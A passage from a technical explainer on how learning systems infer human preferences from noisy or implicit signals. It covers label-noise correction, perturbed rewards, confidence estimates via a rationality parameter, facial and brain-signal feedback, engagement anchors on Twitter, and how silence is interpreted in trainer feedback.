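0.3 × C₊ + 0.7 × C₋ = 1.5,

and no numbers can satisfy both. The label "liked" appears 30% of the time whether or not the person likes the plan, so it contains no information to recover. Close to this point the formula still works, but it magnifies chance variation. The denominator is 0.2 if both error rates are 0.4, and only 0.02 if both are 0.49.

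Natarajan and colleagues assume that the error rates add up to less than one. They also derive a relation that makes clear why this matters:

P(label says "liked") = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × P(person likes it) + e₋.

If the factor in brackets is positive, plans that people are more likely to like also get the label "liked" more often. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that a learner can then get the best possible ranking directly from the noisy labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the cut-off. If the factor is negative, the ranking is reversed. The same paper calls it conventional to assume that noisy labels are correct on average.

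The algebra doesn't need that assumption. With both error rates at 0.6, the corrected loss for an observed "liked" is 3 × L₋ − 2 × L₊, so the learner correctly treats the label as evidence for "disliked". But if the learner thinks both rates are 0.4 when they are really 0.6, its corrected loss equals, on average, the loss for the opposite of the true label, so the correction removes the noise but trains the learner towards the wrong answer.

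Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods by flipping labels at random. On an easy artificial dataset, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy on the true labels even when 40% of the training labels were wrong. On a real heart disease dataset, accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels flipped but 57% with 40% flipped, barely above the 56% from always guessing the more common class. They also found that accuracy usually suffered little when they gave the algorithm the wrong error rates. But no true rate in that test exceeded 0.4, so the labels always had the assumed sign.

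Natarajan and colleagues chose the error rates that worked best on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. This can't determine the sign, because swapping "liked" and "disliked" in the true labels, and adjusting the error rates to match, produces exactly the same noisy labels. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most existing methods need to know the error rates, and that earlier researchers who estimated them needed clean labels, several noisy labels per example or further assumptions. If the rates vary, the learner needs them for each kind of case. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of loss correction that allows each example its own error rates. For the second looks, the rates would be 0.1 before booking and 0.9 afterwards.

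In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) apply the same correction to an agent that learns by trial and error but sometimes receives the wrong reward. If the true rewards are +1 and −1 and each flips 30% of the time, their formula replaces an observed +1 with +2.5 and an observed −1 with −2.5. When the true reward is +1, the corrected reward averages 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 1. For more than two reward levels, they arrange the error rates in a table called a confusion matrix and multiply the rewards by its inverse. They prove that a standard learning algorithm still converges to the best behaviour, but it may need many more observations. The variance of the corrected reward grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches one.

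The method can also estimate the error rates. The agent collects many rewards for the same action in the same state, takes the most common one as true, and counts how often the rewards differ from it. This works only if the true reward is always the same for that action and state, and if the most common reward is the true one. If each reward flips 60% of the time, a true +1 will most often be read as −1. The agent would then estimate an error rate of 40%, apply the correction and get an average reward of −1.

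The correction often worked very well when its assumptions held. In CartPole, a pole-balancing game with a maximum score of 200, one common algorithm scored 17 with heavily corrupted rewards. It scored 186 when Wang and colleagues corrected the rewards using the known error rates, and 189 when they used estimated rates. On five Atari games, correction with estimated rates raised scores by an average of 85% at a low noise level and 81% at a higher one. The results varied, and in Seaquest the score fell from 409 to 262 at the higher level.

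*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards and notes that such noise can change which behaviour looks best. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if we assume nothing about how rewards are corrupted.

### Estimating confidence from how well a model explains behaviour

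Some robotics researchers have the learner estimate how much to trust its observation model. They use the rationality parameter β from the choice rule, which sets how closely people's behaviour follows the modelled reward. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model. If a person does something that is unlikely under the model, β should fall, even if the person is behaving perfectly rationally for reasons the robot doesn't know about.

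Suppose a robot expects someone to walk straight to a door. At each step, the person can go straight or sidestep, and the model gives going straight a reward that is higher by 1. The robot considers two values of β equally likely: 3, which predicts a straight step 95% of the time, and 0, which predicts either step half the time. If the person sidesteps, Bayes' rule raises the probability of β = 0 to

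0.5 / (0.5 + 0.047) = 91%.

The robot's prediction for the next straight step falls from 73% to 54%. After a second sidestep, it is 50.4%.

The probability the robot gives to the person not sidestepping will never fall below 50%. Even if the person sidesteps twenty times in a row, the robot will only conclude that it can't tell what they will do next. If it had also considered β = −3, it would soon have predicted more sidesteps. Fisac and colleagues only allow β to be zero or higher. A later paper on the same approach, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), uses a positive β even for low confidence.

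Spreading out the predictions is sensible for avoiding collisions. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. In some of the walks, people went round a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about. In those walks, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and generally stayed further away than versions with β fixed at a high or low value. It also reached its goal sooner. When the model was complete, estimating β did no harm.

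Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β in learning what people want. Their robot arm carries a cup, and people push it to correct its path. The robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table:

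estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push)),

where effort is the squared size of the push, k is its number of dimensions and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, so the difference is small and β is high. If someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the push looks like a very inefficient way to change its height, and β is low.

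The robot uses this estimate to calculate how likely it is that one of its known features explains the push. Its update is then

new reward weights = old reward weights + g × full update,

where g is between 0 and 1. A push that the robot can explain changes its reward weights as usual, while one that it cannot explain changes them little or not at all. This g is a confidence weight, estimated separately for each push, and it can't reverse the update.

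In a study with 12 participants, the robot sometimes lacked the feature that people were correcting. In those cases, estimating β significantly reduced regret, measured here as how far the robot's final path was from the one people were trying to teach. When the robot had the feature, it performed about equally well with or without estimating β. Participants' ratings of whether the robot had completed the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the two methods. This is not surprising, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something false but doesn't learn what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

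The robot can also be highly confident in the wrong meaning. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay away from the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 paths, some of which passed close to the laptop, lowered its confidence, though it still slightly favoured avoiding the laptop.

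Estimating β can't find the sign for a more general reason: the choice rule depends only on β multiplied by the reward. If the early train is better by 1 and β is 3, the rule predicts that the person will choose the early train 95% of the time. If the late train is better by 1 and β is −3, the rule still predicts the early train 95% of the time. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell the two cases apart however much behaviour we observe.

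Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward weights because a learner cannot separate it from β. Even with the size fixed, only their restriction to β ≥ 0 prevents a reward function from being swapped for its exact reverse. The restriction is reasonable for deliberate pushes, because people rarely push a cup up when they want it down.

It is much less safe for pauses. Suppose a learner assumes that people pause when they would prefer something else, and estimates both the person's preferences and β from pauses alone. If this person in fact pauses over plans they like, the learner can explain their behaviour very well by inferring that they dislike those plans, with a high β. Its confidence would fall only if other evidence, such as explicit answers, conflicted with this inference. It could then stop relying on pauses, but it would need to allow negative values of β to interpret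 them correctly.

### Detecting a signal and knowing what it means

A system may be very sure that a pause occurred and have no idea what it means. Let d be the probability that the assistant detects correctly whether the person paused, and m the probability that a correctly detected signal, read in the assumed way, agrees with the preference. The final reading is right if both steps are right or if both are wrong, because two errors cancel out. If the errors are independent,

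q = d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − m).

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses the same formula for judges who assess the reliability of experts and are sometimes mistaken. Putting q into the weight formula gives these values:

| Reliability of the meaning, m | Weight if d = 0.7 | Weight if d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Better detection increases the magnitude of the correct weight, whether the weight is positive or negative. As long as the detector is right more than half the time, the weight's sign depends only on m.

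Software can usually time a pause almost perfectly, but a precisely timed pause can still be weak evidence. An assistant that used its detection confidence of 0.99 as q would give each pause a weight of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. If m is 0.6, that weight is more than eleven times too large. If m is 0.4, it also has the wrong sign, and a more accurate timer would increase the error by raising q.

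## Calibrating a signal against known outcomes

An assistant can find out whether a pause counts for or against a plan by looking at pauses in cases where it already knows what the person wanted. Suppose it has records of 50 trips the person was glad to have taken and 50 they regretted. The person paused before accepting 15 of the first group and 30 of the second. The log-likelihood ratio of a pause is then log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, so for this person a pause counts against a plan. The difference between the two pause rates is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

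The assistant can now apply that weight to new plans, as long as pauses keep meaning the same thing. There is some doubt about this even in this example, because the person accepted all 100 trips and may pause for other reasons before refusing one.

### Faces and known rewards

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, calibrated facial reactions this way. They paid participants according to how well a simulated taxi did, so they knew what the participants wanted. The taxi drove around a small grid, earning $6 for each passenger and losing $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. It switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave participants plenty to react to.

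Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three sessions. To get implicit feedback rather than deliberate teaching, the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A neural network then learned to use a person's facial and head movements to predict which of the three rewards had just occurred. The network received no information about the game, so it could later be applied to other tasks.

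The recordings showed why calibration was necessary. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, but smiles, which were common, had no strong link to either. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval.

To work out what a person wants, the learner combines the network's predictions over many events. Suppose it doesn't know which of three objects is the passenger, and the taxi hits each object once. From the person's reactions, the network gives these probabilities:

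| Object hit | Reward was +6 | Reward was −1 | Reward was −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the objects. If A is worth +6, B −1 and C −5, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. The reverse assignment gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016. The six products add up to 0.242, so the first assignment has a probability of 41% and its reverse 7%, compared with 17% each at the start. Further events would widen the gap between them.

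Cui and colleagues scored the inferred rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random guesses. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the participants' faces with the objects disguised. They averaged 0.21, and the best scored 0.57. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on sessions held out of training (p = 0.0024). These sessions came from the same 17 people as the training sessions, so this result does not show that the network would work on new people.

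In a small online test, ten new people watched a taxi that updated its beliefs from their live reactions. In nine cases, it earned more than a taxi moving at random. In seven, the ranking it finally rated most probable was one that leads to the best behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the participants were friends of the researchers and watched at home without payment or practice, which the researchers suspect made the results worse.

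They also tested transfer to a new task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects, and earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. These actions took longer than the taxi's moves, so the researchers used the network's output to score how positive the reaction was and averaged the score over each clip. They then averaged across participants to rank eight clips, and this ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The result is encouraging, but it rests on eight clips and on people whose faces the network had already seen. Participants in both tasks were also paid for success and had nothing to do but watch.

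Facial reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike. Of the starting beliefs the researchers tried, the learner had the most trouble recovering from a 90% belief in a ranking that swapped these two penalties.

A designer who cannot set people's rewards can calibrate against explicit feedback instead. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam (498 after exclusions) as they trained a computer player of Super Mario by pressing keys for approval and disapproval. The researchers then trained a network to use two seconds of video around each key press to predict which key the person had pressed, and tested it only on people it had not been trained on.

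| What participants were told or shown | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a leaderboard of friends and family | 73% |
| Use both, with the leaderboard | 78% |

Random guessing gave about 50%. If errors are equally common in both directions, an accuracy of 66% gives a weight of 0.66 and one of 78% gives 1.27. The first row is the closest to implicit feedback, since telling people to use their faces encourages them to pose. All the videos came from moments when a person had chosen to judge the player, so the test leaves out smiles unrelated to the player. Li and colleagues name such smiles as an unsolved problem.

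### Brain responses to mistakes

One brain response that scalp electrodes can detect seems to have a more fixed meaning. When people make or see a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential, a dip in voltage about 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a peak at about 200 to 500. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to train agents with this response. It is automatic, so people can give feedback without pressing anything. A decoder still has to find it among other brain activity, and designers train the decoder on recordings where they know whether an error occurred.

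Feedback of this kind is mostly negative. A response suggests that the agent did something wrong, but when no response is detected, the person may have approved, they may not have been looking, or the decoder may have missed their reaction. Some designers treat the lack of a detected response as praise, and others ignore it.

Suppose a decoder detects a response after 80% of errors and falsely reports one after 10% of correct moves. A detected response then has a log-likelihood ratio of log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 in favour of an error, and no response has a ratio of log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. Now suppose the person looks away half the time, and the decoder reports a response in 10% of those cases. The detection rate after errors falls to 45%. The ratio for a detected response drops by just over a quarter, to log(0.45/0.1) = 1.50, which is still fairly strong evidence of an error. The ratio for no response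 shrinks by about two thirds, to log(0.55/0.9) = −0.49. Poole and Lee suggest also recording gaze, which could show whether the person was looking at the agent and what they were reacting to.

Even a reliable error signal rules out only the move the agent made, so an agent with five possible moves still has four candidates for the right one. An experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Poole and Lee describe, avoids this problem by offering only two options. The person watches two clips and silently decides which is better, and then the computer picks one at random. An error response means that the person preferred the other clip. The decoder was right only 67% of the time, but the agents learned almost as well as they did from explicit answers.

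In a more demanding test, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past four obstacles. They used recordings from 12 people and trained decoders on data from the other participants. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. The arm's reward from the brain signal was

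reward = 1 − probability of an error response,

so it received nearly full reward whenever the decoder found nothing. The researchers added this to the ordinary task reward and compared three ways of training:

| Source of reward | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Task completion and collisions only | 0.00 |
| The same, plus brain signals | 0.39 |
| The same, plus a hand-designed reward for following a good path | 0.54 |

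The brain signals clearly helped. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to the hand-designed reward, which seems generous given the gap between 0.39 and 0.54, although results varied widely between runs. Of the three weights they tried for the brain signal, the largest, 0.7, gave the highest returns. A large weight helps here because the decoder's training had already established the signal's sign.

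The 12 people never saw this arm. Their brain activity came from an older dataset, recorded while they watched a different robot, and the researchers replayed it during the simulation. The replayed responses could be informative only if something other than those people determined which of the arm's moves counted as errors. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn despite a decoder's mistakes, but not that someone watching this robot would respond when it came too close to an obstacle, or that the response would reflect their own preferences.

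*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar benefit for an arm reaching past obstacles, again with decoders trained beforehand. The size of the benefit depended on the weight given to the signals, but a single well-chosen weight sped up learning consistently across participants.

### One explicit signal as an anchor

A social network cannot pay millions of users to want particular posts, and it rarely knows what they wanted, but it may have one signal that it can interpret with some confidence. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used such a signal, Twitter's "See less often" button, as an anchor for interpreting the others. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They treated whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and drew a network showing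 which behaviours depend on that variable and on one another.

The anchor has to meet three conditions. People must press the button at different rates for valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they do. No other behaviour in the network may depend on the button. And once someone has pressed it, knowing what they did beforehand must not change the probability that they valued the notification.

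A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications, and we assume that users value half of them. The log contains:

- 20,000 clicks
- 2,000 replies, all of them after a click
- 2,000 uses of "See less often", of which 600 came after a click, and 30 of those 600 also came with a reply.

The simplest approach assumes that pressing the button depends only on value. The 2,000 complaints are then a fair sample of the 50,000 unvalued notifications. Since 30% of the complaints came after a click, users must have clicked on 30% of the unvalued notifications, or 15,000. That leaves 5,000 clicks on valued ones, so

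P(valued | click) = 5,000 / 20,000 = 25%.

This is below the starting point of 50%, so a click would count against a notification. But people may click to see what a notification is about before they complain, which would make clicks more common on notifications that draw complaints than on unvalued notifications in general. The network needs a link from clicking to complaining, and the method then needs another way to estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value.

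Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing notifications chosen at random with those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. Suppose that users click on 12% of the random notifications. Among the 50,000 unvalued notifications in the log, 6,000 then got a click, which leaves 14,000 clicks on valued ones:

P(valued | click) = 14,000 / 20,000 = 70%.

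The click now counts in favour of the notification. The anchor can then be used to interpret replies. Of the 6,000 clicks on unvalued notifications, 600 led to a complaint, or one in ten. If replying and complaining are independent once we know that someone clicked and did not value the notification, the 30 replies that came with complaints represent 300 replies to unvalued notifications. The other 1,700 replies were to valued ones:

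P(valued | reply) = 1,700 / 2,000 = 85%.

Nobody had to label a single reply. The meaning of a reply came from the anchor, the network and the comparison with random notifications.

Milli and colleagues applied the full method to three days of Twitter notification data from millions of users. The table gives the probability that a user valued a notification after each behaviour, under three networks. The starting probability was 0.5.

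| Behaviour | Every behaviour depends only on value | Adds required steps, such as clicking before replying | Also links clicking and opening to complaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Follow a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Turn off notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |

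Most of the zeros in the first column are negative probabilities that the researchers rounded up. A negative probability clearly indicates that the network's assumptions are wrong. The second network produces no such obvious warning for most behaviours, but four of these have the opposite sign in the full network, even though the data and the anchor are the same in both cases.

The full network also lets the meaning of a signal depend on the situation. If a user opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that they valued it rose to 0.91. If they clicked it in the notifications tab and then stayed a long time, the probability was 0.64, about the same as for the click alone. Someone who clicks in the tab was already using the app, so the notification is less likely to be the reason they stayed.

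These results do not confirm that the signs are right. The researchers expected every behaviour except turning off notifications to raise the probability of value, and they added the missing links when the second network did not show this. They recommend comparing the probabilities with what users say they value, but did not do so themselves. The figure of 0.93 for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later study of X by Epstein and colleagues, which found no clear relationship between replies and users' values. This disagreement is a reason to check, although the two studies measured different things and a user might be glad of a notification about a post they want to argue with.

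In the example, clicks count as a good sign only because users click more often on the algorithm's notifications than on random ones, and we assumed that the algorithm's are more valuable. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks with misleading previews, the method would still count clicks as a good sign. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the comparison a heuristic. People who press "See less often" may also differ from those who never do. If they are unusually argumentative, their replies are a poor guide to how often other people reply to things they don't value.

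The choice of anchor needs its own evidence. People used Twitter's "favourite" button to bookmark tweets or end conversations, as well as to show they liked a tweet, so a favourite isn't necessarily a positive anchor.

### When the mapping changes

Every method here learns what a signal means in one setting and applies it in another. One kind of change between settings is easy to correct. Suppose people frown after 60% of bad moves and 20% of good ones, and half the moves during calibration were bad. A frown then means a 75% chance that the move was bad. If only 10% of moves are bad in the new task, the chance is

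(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

The frown has a log-likelihood ratio of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 in both tasks. A system should therefore carry over this ratio, rather than the 75%, and combine it with the frequency of bad moves in the new task.

Such corrections fail if the ratio changes. For example, people who frown at mistakes in a taxi game may frown in concentration when solving a puzzle, so a frown there could even be evidence that a move was good.

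The evidence on whether mappings carry over is mixed. The museum study found a fairly stable link between faces and key presses across people, but they were all playing the same game in the same place. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) used another brain-imaging method, which measures changes in blood oxygen with near-infrared light. It found that brain activity contained information about how well an agent was doing, but most of the models transferred poorly to new people and new tasks. Possible reasons include inattentive participants, the delay in the signal, and real differences between brains.

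The signal may also depend on what the person is doing. Poole and Lee report that error-related potentials differ slightly between people who make an error and people who see one, so a decoder calibrated on spectators may do worse with someone who is sharing the controls. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) recorded people both while they watched an agent and while they took a more active part, in a robot task and two simple games.

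Brain signals also drift over time, sometimes from one trial to the next, as background activity changes. The response to an error depends on how often errors happen, so as the agent improves and makes fewer errors, the responses may look less like the ones the decoder was trained on. Researchers have tried to handle drift by updating decoders continuously or by looking for features that stay the same across people and tasks.

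People can also change their behaviour once they know a system is using it. In the museum, telling participants to use facial expressions made their faces more expressive and easier to classify. Cui and colleagues warn that people might instead react deliberately to manipulate an agent. A mapping learned from people who didn't know its purpose may therefore not apply to people who do.

A designer can check a mapping with a few known cases from the new setting. If a signal agrees with the preference 80% of the time, the majority of 11 independent known cases gives the right sign about 99% of the time. If it agrees only 60% of the time, the majority of 25 cases is right about 85% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 cases. If there are no known cases, the system has to work out what the signal means while it learns the task.

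## Learning what a signal means while learning the task

If a dog trainer gives a treat for every good response and otherwise does nothing, no reaction means the dog got it wrong, but if the trainer only ever scolds, no reaction means the dog got it right. A learner that has just met its trainer doesn't know which kind of trainer it has, so it has to learn the trainer's habits along with the task.

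### Silence and the trainer's habits

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms for this problem. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) assumes that the learner knows the trainer's habits, while inferring SABL (I-SABL) infers them.

Both use the same observation model. After each action, the trainer judges whether it was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. If the trainer thinks the action was right, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punish it. Therefore

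P(praise | right) = (1 − ε) × (1 − μ₊)

P(praise | wrong) = ε × (1 − μ₊)

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence | wrong) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋.

The formulas for punishment mirror those for praise. Dividing the first line by the second gives (1 − ε)/ε, so the trainer's habits cancel out and praise always means the same thing. They don't cancel out for silence. With ε = 0.1, three kinds of trainer look like this:

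| Habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence given right) | P(silence given wrong) | Log-likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −1.52 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | +1.52 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The log ratio for praise is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so silence from a trainer with a one-sided habit is about two thirds as strong as an explicit comment.

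In Loftin and colleagues' main task, the learner appears on screen as a dog that should chase rats away. A rat comes from one of 12 places and the dog runs in one of four directions, one of which is right. Suppose the dog starts with a probability of 25% for each direction, runs left, and the trainer says nothing. SABL multiplies the probability of "left is right" by P(silence | right) and the other three by P(silence | wrong), then rescales them to add up to one. For a trainer who mostly praises, that gives

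P(left) = (0.25 × 0.18) / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) = 0.045 / 0.66 = 7%.

The same silence raises the probability that left was correct to 60% if the trainer mostly punishes, and leaves it at 25% if the trainer both rewards and punishes. SABL then takes the most probable action, so the next time a rat comes from that place, the dog will run left again with the trainer who mostly punishes and try another direction with the one who mostly rewards.

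I-SABL starts without knowing μ₊ and μ₋. Suppose it considers only the two one-sided habits and finds them equally likely. A silence would then have a probability of 0.5 whether or not the action was right, so on its own it says nothing about the action. Now suppose the trainer praises something. Someone who mostly praises is nine times as likely to do this as someone who mostly punishes, so the learner is 90% sure that it has the first kind of trainer. If the dog runs left for a rat from a new place and hears nothing, the average probabilities of silence are

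right: 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244

wrong: 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756,

and the probability that left was right falls from 25% to 10%. One word of praise, about a different rat, has given the silence a sign.

The full algorithm lets μ₊ and μ₋ take any value from 0 to 1. It starts from a guess about the task, works out which habits would make the feedback so far probable, and uses them to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

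α × (times praised − times punished) + β × (times met with silence),

where α is log((1 − ε)/ε) and β is the log-likelihood ratio of silence, averaged over the possible habits. Unlike a confidence weight, β can be negative. I-SABL can learn its sign because praise and punishment act as anchors. Their signs are assumptions too, since the model takes trainers to be right more often than wrong.

### What trainers did

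Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by how often the person commented on right and wrong actions. They recruited volunteers from a university and from dog-training communities, and paid other people to do the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The right-hand column combines the three Mechanical Turk studies that varied the learner's appearance.

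| Habit | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Mechanical Turk (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually commented on both | 41% | 86% |
| Usually commented only on right actions | 55% | 11% |
| Usually commented only on wrong actions | 3% | 1% |
| Rarely commented | 1% | 2% |

Silence therefore usually meant a mild "no" from the volunteers, and was much less informative from the paid workers. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to rely on praise. Drawing the learner as a robot instead of a dog made no significant difference. When the dog yelped after a punishment, people relied on praise in 24% of sessions, compared with 10% to 14% without the yelp, but this difference was not significant either.

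In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed that trainers commented on right and wrong actions equally often, so it ignored silence. It still did much better than two algorithms that treated praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and averaged them. The dog learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions with SABL and in 17% and 19% with the others. The second study compared I-SABL with this version of SABL, and the dog learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. Most people in the second study had trained dogs, and many relied on praise, so I-SABL had plenty of meaningful silences to learn from. Its advantage appeared late in training, as one would expect, because it needed some explicit feedback before it could interpret silence.

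A simulation shows how much a wrong assumption slows learning. Simulated trainers with known habits taught a learner to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding certain obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps the learner took to identify the right task out of 192 possibilities.

| What the learner assumed | Trainer does both | Trainer mostly praises | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
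| Nothing (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Trainer does both | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Trainer mostly praises | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Trainer mostly punishes | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

With one-sided trainers, a learner that ignored silence needed more than twice as long but still learned the task. A learner that gave silence the wrong sign failed in most runs. I-SABL started without knowing what silence meant, but did only modestly worse as a result. With a trainer who mostly punished, it needed an average of 15 explicit comments, because it correctly took the growing silence as approval. These trainers followed the algorithm's own model exactly and never changed their habits, which made them easier to learn from than real trainers.

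### Telling people what silence will mean

Telling people how the system will interpret their silence might remove the need to infer what it means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man. After each move, the volunteers could press one key for "correct action", press another for "bad action", or do nothing. They were silent 30% of the time on average.

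All participants first judged two videos without being told anything about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that participants would not recognise them. A learning algorithm then played 1,000 games using each set of judgements, and the researchers used its average score to measure how useful the judgements were.

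| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Neither instruction helped, and the first did clear harm. It also had people press "correct" only when they were sure a move was the best one, so the learner may have missed a good deal of useful praise.

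Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the algorithm interpreted the silences. Counting them as "good" worked best, even with judgements from people who had been told that silence would count as "bad". Invented judgements that called every move good also worked better than ones that called every move bad. The recorded players were much better than random, so any rule that favoured their moves would have helped. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of what people meant by their silence from the effect of the quality of the play. Cederborg and colleagues say that testing this properly would take a range of games with different proportions of good moves.

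### Silence as a choice among kinds of feedback

SABL treats a trainer's habits as fixed numbers. Jeon and colleagues, whose reward-rational choice framework treats behaviour as an implicit choice, suggest deriving such numbers from what the person wants. Someone who can respond in several ways first chooses what kind of feedback to give, and that choice is evidence in its own right. They call it the meta-choice:

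P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ × expected reward of kind i) / Σ exp(β₀ × expected reward of kind j).

The expected reward of a kind of feedback is the average reward of the outcomes it tends to lead to, and β₀ sets how carefully the person chooses between kinds.

We can apply this to silence by treating it as one of the kinds of signal. Suppose the travel assistant shows a plan that it will book unless the person types a correction. The plan has a reward of 1 if the person likes it and −2 if they don't, and a correction leads on average to a plan worth 0.5. With β₀ = 1, the person stays silent with probability 0.62 if they like the plan and 0.08 if they don't. Silence therefore has a log-likelihood ratio of +2.10, which is strong evidence that the person likes the plan.

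Now suppose that the assistant keeps the plan only if the person says "good", and otherwise finds another one, again worth 0.5 on average. The probability of silence is then 0.38 if the person likes the first plan and 0.92 if they don't, which gives a log ratio of −0.90.

The sign has flipped because silence has different consequences. A designer therefore has some control over what silence means, since the meaning depends partly on the assistant's default action. This works only if the person knows the default and is paying attention. The formula also has no term for effort. Someone who hates typing may let a mediocre plan stand, and the assistant would wrongly infer that they are satisfied.

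### Praise that depends on how the learner was doing

SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay constant, and most trainers in the first volunteer study did keep the same habit from the first half of a session to the second. But one participant described ignoring mistakes early on, while the dog was new to the task, and punishing them later. Early in the session, this person's silence could mean that the dog had not yet got it right, but by the end it would have meant that the action was fine.

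Explicit feedback can change its meaning in the same way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. In the first two rounds, a bad dog cut through the green, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and these were their ratings of the first step of that round:

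| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
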